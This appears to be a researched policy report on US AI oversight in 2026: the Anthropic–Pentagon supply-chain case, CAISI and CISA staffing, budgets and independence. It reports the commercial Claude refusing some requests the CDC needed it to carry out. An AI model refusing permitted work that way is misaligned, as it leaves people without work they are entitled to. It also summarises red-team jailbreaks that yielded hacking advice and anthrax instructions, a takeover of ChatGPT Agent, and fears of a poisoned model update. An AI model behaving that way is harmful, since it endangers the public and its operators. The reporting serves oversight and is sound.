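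Lin found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the label. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model after delivering it, and the government then argued instead that the company might poison an update. But the government did not explain why the Pentagon's own tests would miss the sabotage, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

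The memo also complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Two days after writing it, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his powers as president. Under her ruling, the Pentagon may still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

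The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case involved the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person," so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

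The judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin attributed the designation to Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority attributed it to the company's refusal to accept contract terms, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates. The D.C. Circuit had been more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation during the case. It cited the danger of judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

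The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but those contractors can still use it for other customers. Lin's ruling stops agencies from carrying out Trump's government-wide ban. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the ruling.

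On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Oversight or leverage?

The Pentagon's defenders see the designation as a reasonable precaution by a customer. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes for the America First Policy Institute that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders may not want to learn during an operation that they need a company's permission. The designation also stops other contractors from building Claude into products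 they sell to the Pentagon, which canceling Anthropic's own contract would not have done.

There is some evidence that a supplier's choices can interfere with government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention needed it to carry out. Lin found no sign of malice, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

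The events around the designation make it look more like leverage. Hegseth offered to withhold the label if Anthropic signed, which would have been odd if he suspected the company of sabotage. At the February meeting he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not mention any security flaw. The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it that spring. As the law blog Notice & Comment points out, the Pentagon could also have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels, but it chose a rarely used statute.

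Anthropic's two limits were meant to manage AI risk, since the company did not think Claude was safe for those uses. The Pentagon fairly argued that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. But it did not show that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. OMB's rules for high-impact AI come closer to oversight because they require an agency to find out how a system performs before relying on it.

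The dispute could also affect what other suppliers tell the government, because a developer that doubts its model is ready for a military task now has a commercial reason to keep those doubts out of its contract. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

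## Staff: hiring, pay and losses

Testing an AI model takes people who know how models work and how they fail. AI companies compete hard to hire those people, and in 2025 the federal government lost many of the ones it had.

### How an AI specialist gets a federal job

Most federal civilian jobs are in the competitive service. To fill these jobs, an agency advertises the post, scores applicants against set criteria, gives veterans an advantage and chooses from the top of the list. Congress created the system to stop politicians from giving jobs to their friends, but it is slow. GAO, the audit office, took an average of about 103 days to fill its mission-critical jobs in fiscal year 2024, according to Government Executive (2026). GAO has its own personnel rules, so this is only a rough guide to other agencies.

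Several other routes avoid some of these steps.

| Route | How it works | Main drawback for AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | An agency facing a severe shortage of candidates can choose any qualified applicant without scoring or ranking | The usual pay limits still apply |
| Excepted service | OPM, the federal hiring office, exempts certain jobs from the competitive rules, so an agency can recruit a particular person | OPM has to approve the exemption |
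| Staff loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | A university, nonprofit or federally funded research center lends an employee and can share the cost | AI companies cannot lend staff this way |
| Special government employee | An outside expert works for the government for up to 130 days a year and can keep a private job | Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid |

OPM has approved direct hiring for technical AI jobs through 2028, Mahmood notes. CAISI used direct hiring to advertise for a technical specialist on its Frontier Assessment team, with an appointment of up to four years. Applicants did not need a degree, but they needed a résumé of no more than two pages, a drug test and a financial disclosure form. The person hired could also face a one-year trial period, after which they would lose the job unless the government certified in writing that keeping them "advances the public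 interest."

CAISI hires only US citizens, which rules out many researchers at American AI companies. It also takes guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

### A federal salary and an AI company's pay

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal jobs, has 15 grades and capped salaries at $195,200 in 2025. NIST uses its own broad pay bands, with a similar limit. In December 2025 NIST advertised a CAISI research scientist job at $120,579 to $195,200. CAISI's 2026 advertisement for agent security researchers offered up to $197,200.

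Mahmood compares the 2025 limit with figures from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data, which put median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. An engineer earning $500,000 who moved to a federal job at the top of the General Schedule would take a pay cut of $304,800. A 25% bonus, usually the most an agency can give without OPM's approval, would add $48,800. A further $10,000 award would exceed the $250,600 limit on salary, bonuses and awards combined. Even at that limit, the engineer would give up about $250,000 a year, or nearly $1 million over a four-year appointment.

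The pay gap is wider for senior people. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* estimates that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the federal pay limit, and senior researchers five times the limit or more. Company pay usually includes stock, which can lose its value, so a federal salary is more predictable. OPM can also approve "critical position pay" above the normal maximum for particular jobs.

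Owning stock can also limit what new hires do, because federal employees generally may not work on matters that could affect their own investments. A former OpenAI researcher who still owned a large stake in the company could not test its models for CAISI without selling the shares or getting a waiver. The researcher could avoid work involving OpenAI instead, but a small testing office would then lose much of the benefit of hiring them. Federal ethics officials can let some employees who have to sell postpone the capital gains tax, but those employees still miss any later rise in the share price.

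The Federation of American Scientists suggests getting around the pay rules with a new federally funded research center, which a university or nonprofit would run for the Commerce Department. It could offer more competitive salaries. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages, works this way. Recent centers of this kind have taken about 18 months to establish.

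### Biden's hiring drive and the 2025 cuts

Biden's 2023 order on AI started a "National AI Talent Surge" to bring technical experts into federal agencies. The White House reported 250 hires by October 2024, and the task force in charge planned to add more than 500 people by September 2025, according to Lawfare. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* cites an earlier projection of 750 hires by that date, but that number included "AI-enabling" staff as well as AI specialists.

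Many of these people were still new when Trump took office. Federal employees are usually on probation for about their first year, when agencies can fire them more easily. The administration and its cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), dismissed many probationary workers. A court later ruled the firings illegal but did not order agencies to reinstate many of those affected, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

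Bennett (2025), in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, reported that most of the surge's recruits were gone by April. According to The Independent, Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had helped hire about 250 of them, estimated that only about 10% remained, which would be around 25 people. No official count confirms her estimate, but it fits what other former officials told Bennett.

In the same month that Bennett's article appeared, the administration told every agency to find and recruit more AI experts. But its broader effort to shrink the government removed many experts who already had clearances, colleagues and some knowledge of their agency's systems. Quirarte expected the firings to make recruitment "really hard."

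### The US Tech Force

The administration froze hiring for most of 2025, then resumed recruiting for its priorities, although officials expected the workforce to stay far smaller than before (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, which places early-career engineers and data scientists in agencies for about two years. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wanted a first group of 1,000, possibly by the end of March.

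Tech Force attracted more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to Mahmood. By late May it had made 180 to 200 hires, but only 10 had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Kupor blamed a "heavyweight process" and confusion among agencies' personnel offices about which rules applied. Robles's *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (2026) reported that about 500 engineers had started by mid-November. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) put this at roughly half the initial goal and quoted Kupor as saying the program "is going really well."

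The Tech Force has brought in about twice as many people as Biden's talent surge did in its first year. By Nextgov/FCW's count, almost 20,000 technology workers left the government under the 2025 cuts, and the Tech Force has replaced a small fraction of them. Laid-off federal workers normally get priority for other government jobs, but not for jobs in the Tech Force.

Tech Force pays $150,000 to $200,000, far above the $86,000 starting salary in Washington at the US Digital Corps, an older program for young technologists. The higher pay should help with recruiting. But its members enter at grade 14, one of the highest on the General Schedule, and a person familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that applicants lacked the experience usual for that grade.

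The Tech Force also recruits managers from private companies, who take leave from their jobs to work in government. In March 2026 the Justice Department approved a plan to let them keep their deferred pay, which worried ethics experts. Nvidia is one of the program's partners. If one of its managers helped an agency choose computer chips while still expecting money from Nvidia, the public could reasonably doubt the choice.

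Few of the new engineers are likely to evaluate frontier models. Kupor planned to use some of OPM's own recruits to look for fraud in federal health insurance, for example. The Tech Force matters more for cybersecurity. Executive Order 14409 required OPM to expand the program's hiring of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days, and in August OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*).

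### How many people work at CAISI?

CAISI does not publish a headcount, but a few dozen is a reasonable but rough estimate for mid-2026. In July 2026 Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) had put UK AISI at roughly 100 employees in May 2026. Together, these figures suggest that CAISI had fewer than about 35 people. The real number could be higher, because UK AISI has policy and operations teams in addition to more than 100 technical staff. If UK AISI employed 180 people in all, CAISI could have had close to 60.

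NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams:

- Agent Security, which studies how attackers can hijack AI agents
- Applied Systems, which measures how people use AI in real settings
- Chem/Bio
- Cyber
- Frontier Assessment, which tracks the overall abilities of American and foreign models
- Partnerships, which handles agreements with companies and work on standards

At the end of September 2026 none of the six was hiring, so faster hiring procedures would not have helped. Direct-hire authority is useful only to an office that has vacancies and money to fill them. CAISI had 17 tasks from the AI Action Plan at the time, so an office of 35 would have had about two people for each, even if nobody worked on company agreements.

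The evidence on departures is also incomplete. In February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, and Lawfare cites an Axios report that the layoffs might "gut" the safety institute. More than 700 people left NIST during 2025, according to APS News (2026), but most of NIST's work is unrelated to AI, and the total does not show how many came from CAISI. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had "experienced departures," without giving a number. The turnover of CAISI's directors and the White House's plan to move three senior CAISI officials would matter more in a small office than in a large one.

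Some well-known researchers stayed. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions, was CAISI's head of AI safety in July. An office this size depends heavily on a few people like him, and it may struggle to replace them at federal salaries.

### CISA: more work with fewer people

CISA began 2025 with a little over 3,000 employees. By June it had lost roughly 1,000, according to *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025). Those who left included members of its red teams, who, with permission, break into computer systems to find weaknesses before criminals do, according to *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026). David Stern, the driving force behind a program that warned organizations of likely ransomware attacks, also left.

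Executive Order 14409 then gave CISA more work. The agency had 30 days to issue directives to strengthen the security of civilian agencies' systems and expand services that use AI for defense. It also had to help state and local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These duties added to its share of the work on classified tests and early access to models.

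The administration's plans for CISA conflict. In March 2026, its acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire about 300 people to fill gaps left by the cuts. The president's 2027 budget, published the following month, proposed cutting CISA's funding by $707 million and eliminating nearly 900 more positions, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. Some of those positions may already be empty, and Congress does not have to accept the proposal. But the prospect of losing 900 positions makes it hard to recruit engineers.

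Even after a hire is agreed, the person can take months to start. In September, CISA had roughly 250 prospective employees waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If all of them joined, they would replace about a quarter of the people who had left. Andersen was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff.

Supporters of the cuts argue that they removed inefficiency across the government. DOGE claimed more than $215 billion in savings across all agencies, but Dominik Lett, a budget analyst at the Cato Institute, told reporters that errors in its accounts made the savings hard to verify. Even an accurate government-wide total would not show whether CISA could spare a third of its staff.

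There are signs that it could not. Greig reports that state and local officials and business leaders had complained to a senator of "reduced responsiveness and support." Ma and Montgomery (2025) argue in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* that the cuts left CISA less able to help critical infrastructure operators and to share early warnings of attacks. Most of this evidence comes from the agency's users and political supporters, so it may exaggerate the damage. House Democrats asked GAO in August for an independent review, and GAO was still deciding whether to do one.

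CISA's other problem that spring was its late access to Mythos, which more staff alone would not have solved. UK AISI, which is far smaller than CISA, published test results six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times. Another delay in CISA's access would be even more awkward now that the agency has to help others get advanced models.

### What a larger institute found

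UK AISI's work gives some idea of what a bigger testing office can do. Its red team, led by Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, got around the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. In another test, which The New York Times watched, the team used software to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The institute reported major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

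According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. A system card is a company's description of a model's abilities, risks and test results.

The system cards are not enough evidence to credit the difference to staff numbers. CAISI may have found flaws that the companies fixed without naming it, or that officials classified. Others could have gone unpublished because of the June halt to its public assessments, although NIST has since listed CAISI work on a new Chinese model. CAISI does find serious flaws. In 2025, for example, it discovered a way to take over ChatGPT Agent.

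UK AISI also has several times CAISI's funding, and says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources. It works closely with British intelligence agencies, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. A company might give UK AISI's researchers better access for any of these reasons. Nobody has published a fair test of the effect of staffing, which would compare two offices with the same models, computing power and time but different numbers of evaluators.

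Pay explains less of the gap than one might expect. UK AISI pays employees other than senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000), almost exactly the 2025 limit on the General Schedule. Many gave up much higher pay at AI companies, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. This suggests that a government office can recruit some excellent researchers without matching company salaries if it offers interesting work and close access to new models. The freedom to publish probably helps too, so restrictions on CAISI's reports could make recruiting harder.

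### Would more staff mean better oversight?

More staff would probably help with testing itself. Evaluators looking for a jailbreak have to try many approaches, and under Executive Order 14409 they may have less than a month with a model. If three developers brought CAISI new models in the same week, a cyber team of five would have to rush the tests or turn a developer away, while a team of 20 could test all three at the same time. Biology needs its own staff too, because an expert in software flaws cannot fill in for a busy virologist. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes 80 to 150 technical staff for an expanded CAISI, in the same range as UK AISI.

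Extra evaluators would still miss things, and UK AISI's findings on Fable did not prevent the Amazon bypass. Companies also would not have to fix the problems those evaluators found. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train and build their top models. Doubling the number of testers at CAISI would not have changed who decided to restrict Mythos and Fable.

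In August 2025 the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, told Nextgov/FCW that the administration also hoped AI could make up for some of the staff losses. The AI Action Plan similarly predicts that AI tools will make the government more efficient, and Mahmood, who supports the plan, wants agencies to adopt them faster.

It is reasonable to hope that good tools will let teams do some oversight work with fewer people. UK AISI's anthrax test shows that software can try thousands of prompts that a person would otherwise have to type, and CAISI's Agent Security team also uses automated red-teaming. An AI model could sort CISA's incoming reports of software flaws or draft a warning to utilities.

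People still have to decide what to test for and whether an alarming result is real. If CAISI used a developer's model to help judge the developer's next model, it would also need people who could recognize the first model's mistakes. Agencies also need staff to install and secure AI tools. Mahmood reports that some agencies have delayed or abandoned AI agents for lack of clear security guidance. The 2025 cuts removed technology workers before the government had shown that AI could do their jobs.

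## Money: what Congress provides and what the work would cost

Congress has given CAISI the same amount, up to $10 million, in each of the past three fiscal years. (A federal fiscal year begins in October, so fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, 2026.) Over those three years, the office took on 17 tasks from the AI Action Plan and began testing models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Three years at $10 million

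Congress first provided money to set up the AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024, while cutting NIST's overall budget by nearly 12%, FedScoop reported. Representatives Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked for another $10 million but did not get it. For fiscal 2025, Congress extended the previous year's spending levels.

For the next year, Trump proposed cutting NIST's budget by almost a third, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers. The final agreement directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, Federal Budget IQ reported. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have followed the instruction by spending $7 million on CAISI and $48 million on other AI research.

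CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies update their computer systems. The General Services Administration announced it in July 2024 (GSA 2024). Stevens called it a "one-time grant," but agencies usually have to repay the fund in full over five years. Estimates usually split the loan evenly between fiscal 2025 and 2026, which gives CAISI a total of about $15 million for each year.

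| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Loan money |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | Loan announced in July |
| 2025 | $10 million, carried over from 2024 | About $5 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | About $5 million |
| 2027 | Not settled in early December 2026 | No new loan |

The even split is only approximate. The Technology Modernization Fund's project page, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, shows that NIST had received the whole loan but committed only $6.2 million of it, so some may be left for 2027. NIST had also repaid 20%. Egan and her coauthors could not tell which account the repayments came from. If they came out of CAISI's appropriation, repaying $10 million over five years would take $2 million a year, a fifth of the office's regular funding.

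### Is the British office six or eight times richer?

The loan explains most of the difference between two widely quoted comparisons with UK AISI. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, put the $10 million appropriation at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. Transformer compared $15 million with a UK AISI budget almost six times as large, or just under $90 million. The two reports nearly agree on UK AISI's budget. Transformer's ratio is more accurate for fiscal 2026, while the Associated Press's better reflects the funding CAISI can count on every year.

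IFP estimates a far larger gap, calculating that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget. That seems too high. US federal spending is roughly four times British government spending, so a British budget of $80 million to $90 million would scale up to about $320 million to $360 million.

### What the Institute for Progress thinks the work would cost

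In 2026, after the release of Mythos, IFP published the most detailed estimate of CAISI's needs. It calculated the staff, computing and outside help each of the office's assigned tasks would require. A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year, and an "equipped" one, able to do all its assigned tasks, would cost up to $84 million.

| Work | Cost in the equipped version | What the limited version could do |
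|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | Recruit some experts, but not work with DARPA or run hackathons |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million | Build basic tests and baseline standards |
| Monitor AI and run the tests | $13.7 million | Check new models for the most serious risks, with little work on foreign AI projects |
| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | Hold meetings twice a year and keep a small team on international standards |
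| Leadership, support staff, computing, contracts and overhead | About $32 million | A smaller share of each |

Most of the money would pay for people. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the 2025 limit on the General Schedule, and multiplies it by 1.8, a figure based on NIST's spending, to cover benefits, buildings and administration. The result is about $350,000 per employee. IFP then adds 10% of salaries for other overhead, and on top of that 10% for contracts and 8% for computing. These assumptions imply roughly 185 employees for the equipped office and fewer than 60 for the limited one.

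The table below shows the most people each budget could support if CAISI bought no computing power and signed no contracts. The last column replaces IFP's salary figure with about $145,500, the average for the new CAISI jobs in NIST's 2027 budget request, and keeps the same multiplier.

| Annual budget | Most staff at $350,000 each | Most staff at NIST's planned salaries ($262,000 each) |
|---|---|---|
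| $10 million (2026 appropriation) | 28 | 38 |
| $15 million (with the loan) | 42 | 57 |
| $27 million (2027 request) | 77 | 103 |
| $84 million (IFP's equipped version) | 240 | 320 |

A real office would fall well below these ceilings because it would also have to pay for computing power, which evaluators need to run a model through thousands of hacking attempts. But the ceilings suggest that CAISI's current budget could not support a staff the size of UK AISI's, even if every applicant accepted a government salary.

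IFP wants a bigger CAISI, and it consulted people at leading AI evaluation organizations, who know what testing costs but probably favor more of it. Its cost estimate assumes the same salary for everyone, which IFP admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. The estimate also assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, which is more doubtful. Once all new models get nearly full marks on a hacking test, it is no longer useful for comparing them, and CAISI would have to pay for a harder one.

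Some of IFP's other choices keep the total down. It budgets few people for tests of general ability, because companies already run these well, and it expects the Energy Department or Homeland Security to share the work on weapons. It also keeps its staffing estimate low for research on backdoors, because people outside the government can do much of that work.

Egan and her coauthors had estimated a lower total, $59.2 million, for an office of 100 people. The staff would include ten specialists each in cyber, biology and Chinese Communist Party influence in AI models. Their cost per employee, $342,000, is almost the same as IFP's, but that means little because both estimates start with salaries near the top of the General Schedule and add about 80%. The estimates differ more on outside help. Egan's team set aside $20 million, about a third of its total, for contracts, grants, events and travel,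 while IFP's percentages imply about $7 million for contracts and grants in a larger budget.

Both plans allow only $5 million to $6 million for computing. Developers could cover some of the shortfall, as Anthropic promised to do after the Fable dispute, but CAISI would then depend on the companies it tests to provide part of its equipment.

### The $27 million request

In April 2026, the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million for fiscal 2027. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists an existing $11 million, slightly more than the appropriation, and a $16 million increase. About $11 million of the increase would go to rapid testing of American and foreign models, and the other $5 million to research and published evaluations, including work on AI that "protects free speech and American values." *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation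 by NIST officials (Gates and Szakal 2026), gives the total as $28 million, apparently because it also counts an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work as part of CAISI's budget.

The request would create 34 jobs at NIST, including five AI evaluations scientists and two senior cyber offense specialists. The two specialists would earn about $144,000 and $169,000, both below the federal salary limit. In the first year, pay and benefits would take only about $5 million of the $16 million, partly because NIST expects the new jobs to be vacant for a quarter of the year on average. Most of the rest would go to research contracts, other outside services and equipment.

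With the increase, NIST planned to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 and 12 in 2029, compared with four and five without it. The number of published evaluations became an awkward measure of success two months later, when the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. That number also excludes CAISI's private work for developers, which may be more useful than a report.

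IFP considers the request a meaningful step that roughly covers its limited version, but notes that officials prepared it before Mythos came out. CAISI would also be growing while NIST, the agency that houses it, shrinks. The administration proposed cutting NIST's budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) explains that much of that drop comes from ending one-time projects that Congress had added. Without those projects, the cut is still about 28%. AI was the only area of NIST's work for which the administration requested a program increase. The same budget would cut $707 million from CISA.

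### The House bill and the $100 million amendment

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, twice the current appropriation but $7 million less than Trump requested for the first year.

Obernolte called his own bill's amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. In Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he concedes that nobody can yet say exactly how much CAISI needs. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, supported a higher amount but did not want it to hold up the bill. Transformer's sources attributed the lower amount to a procedural rule that keeps such bills below a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, then $20 million. Both explanations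 could be true, since members sometimes make a point by offering an amendment they know cannot pass.

Few people openly opposed spending more. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. In July Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources," partly because it has to recruit people who could earn more elsewhere, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the office more money.

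### Why an authorization pays for nothing

The Science Committee can recommend what CAISI should do and how much it should get, but other committees write the spending bills. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only through an appropriation. If Congress authorized $20 million for CAISI but appropriated only $10 million, a manager who hired 30 evaluators based on the larger amount could violate the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit more money than Congress has appropriated.

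An authorization can still help. It gives supporters an official number to cite in budget negotiations, and candidates may be more willing to join an office that Congress expects to last. But a $20 million authorization could also make the $27 million request harder to approve, because House rules let members object to an appropriation above the authorized amount. The House often waives those rules.

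Congress had not settled CAISI's 2027 appropriation by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee had sent its bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), to the full House on May 15. It would give NIST's laboratory programs $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its latest group of spending bills until November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year.

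Meanwhile, the government has been running on a continuing resolution, a temporary law that generally keeps spending at the previous year's rate. It expires on December 11, and negotiations were still under way, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. At $10 million a year, CAISI would have about $2 million for the ten weeks the resolution covers. Agencies usually cannot start new programs under a continuing resolution, so NIST would have trouble filling the 34 proposed jobs before Congress acts. Another full-year extension would leave CAISI with less than it had in 2026, because the loan has no replacement.

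### Moving money inside the Commerce Department

NIST could give CAISI more money without waiting for a larger appropriation. IFP considers roughly 70% of the money in the account that pays for NIST's laboratories flexible. In fiscal 2026 the account held about $1.25 billion, of which Congress had directed $405 million to particular projects, leaving $844 million. Raising CAISI's funding from $10 million to $26 million would take about 2% of the remainder, and raising it to $84 million would take almost 9%.

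The smaller shift looks manageable, especially if the money came from AI work elsewhere in NIST that overlaps with CAISI's. The larger shift would hurt other programs, because the "flexible" money already pays for about 2,300 full-time jobs and for work such as calibrating instruments. NIST must also generally notify the appropriations committees of large shifts, and their members might ask why it was exceeding the "up to $10 million" they had described.

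IFP lists several other sources:

- The Commerce Department has a fund for one-time expenses, usually worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It would suit a purchase of servers better than permanent salaries.
- Other agencies could pay CAISI to evaluate models for them. For example, the Treasury might buy a test of how well a model finds flaws in banking software.
- A proposed law, the EPIC Act, would create a NIST foundation that could accept money from companies and charities for fellowships and joint projects. Donations from AI developers would need careful rules, since CAISI tests their products.

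IFP does not think staff on loan and paid work for other agencies could support even the limited version. Both could help during an emergency, but researchers are unlikely to leave a company for a job that lasts only as long as other agencies keep paying for the work.

### Would more money give the evaluators influence?

Transformer argues that CAISI might still lack the authority to do its job even with as much money as UK AISI. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, expects the House bill's $20 million to let CAISI do what it already does "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more." On this view, Congress could spend $84 million on excellent tests, and no one would be required to act on the results.

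That is a strong argument against treating money as a substitute for legal power, but a weaker one for keeping CAISI small, because officials are more likely to use evidence that is complete and arrives on time. During the June dispute over Fable, for example, an important question was whether other models could produce the same exploit, and Anthropic ran that comparison itself. A larger CAISI might have tested a dozen models over a weekend and given Lutnick an answer from people with no stake in the company. He could have ignored it, but members of Congress could then have asked him why.

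Extra money for testing would do the most good where someone already has a reason to use the results. OpenAI had a reason to use findings about flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and agencies choosing software can use tests of Chinese models. The benefit is less certain for tests of whether an unreleased American model could help someone make a weapon.

Some people think working more closely with the White House could bring CAISI prominence and money, according to ABC News. The White House could ask Congress for more money in the president's next budget, for fiscal 2028. IFP wants that budget to request the full $84 million.

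## Independence: who directs the evaluators and who sees their findings

Closer ties to the White House could bring money to CAISI, but they would give the president's staff more control over what it tests and reports. That control could cause problems if a test embarrassed a company officials favor or contradicted something they had just told the public.

An evaluator's independence depends on who can remove its leader, who sets its work, who controls publication and who funds it. Independence is separate from expertise and legal authority. GAO is largely independent of the agencies it audits, because its head serves a 15-year term that only Congress can end early, but agencies can ignore its recommendations. BIS, the export control bureau, can force companies to act, but its head works for a commerce secretary whom the president can fire at any time. CAISI has skilled evaluators but little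 independence and no power over companies.

### Three leaders in four months

CAISI's director has no fixed term and does not need Senate confirmation, so the administration can replace that person without giving a reason.

In April 2026 the job went to Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer, which attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The Pentagon was fighting the company in court at the time over its supply-chain label.

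It was fair to worry that Burns, who used to work for Anthropic, a company the office tests, might own its stock or go easy on former colleagues. But federal ethics rules already address such conflicts, usually by making people sell shares or stay out of certain cases, and Burns's last employer was publicly known when the administration chose him. Whatever the reason, the next director could see that keeping the job depended on the White House as well as the Commerce Department.

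Chris Fall took over the same month. He had been advising the deputy commerce secretary, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months. Bennet reports that, according to a department official, everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. If so, CAISI went through the dispute over Fable and the delay of GPT-5.6 under a leader whom everyone expected to leave.

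NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. He had spent weeks assessing candidates for the permanent job, and the department expected to name someone within weeks. In early November, more than three months later, the post still had no permanent head. The law that limits how long acting officials can serve covers only posts that need Senate confirmation, so Raman could stay indefinitely.

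Raman's two jobs may make it harder for him to defend an unwelcome finding, because he also has to protect the rest of NIST from the administration's proposed budget cuts. A director with no other responsibilities would have less to lose from an argument with the White House.

### Who sets the work

Lutnick formally decides what CAISI does, but in practice he has shared that role since about April. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the White House's science and cyber chiefs, to manage CAISI with him, according to Reuters. The October plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross would therefore have extended an existing arrangement. The White House official who blamed coordination problems with the department apparently did not think that arrangement was working.

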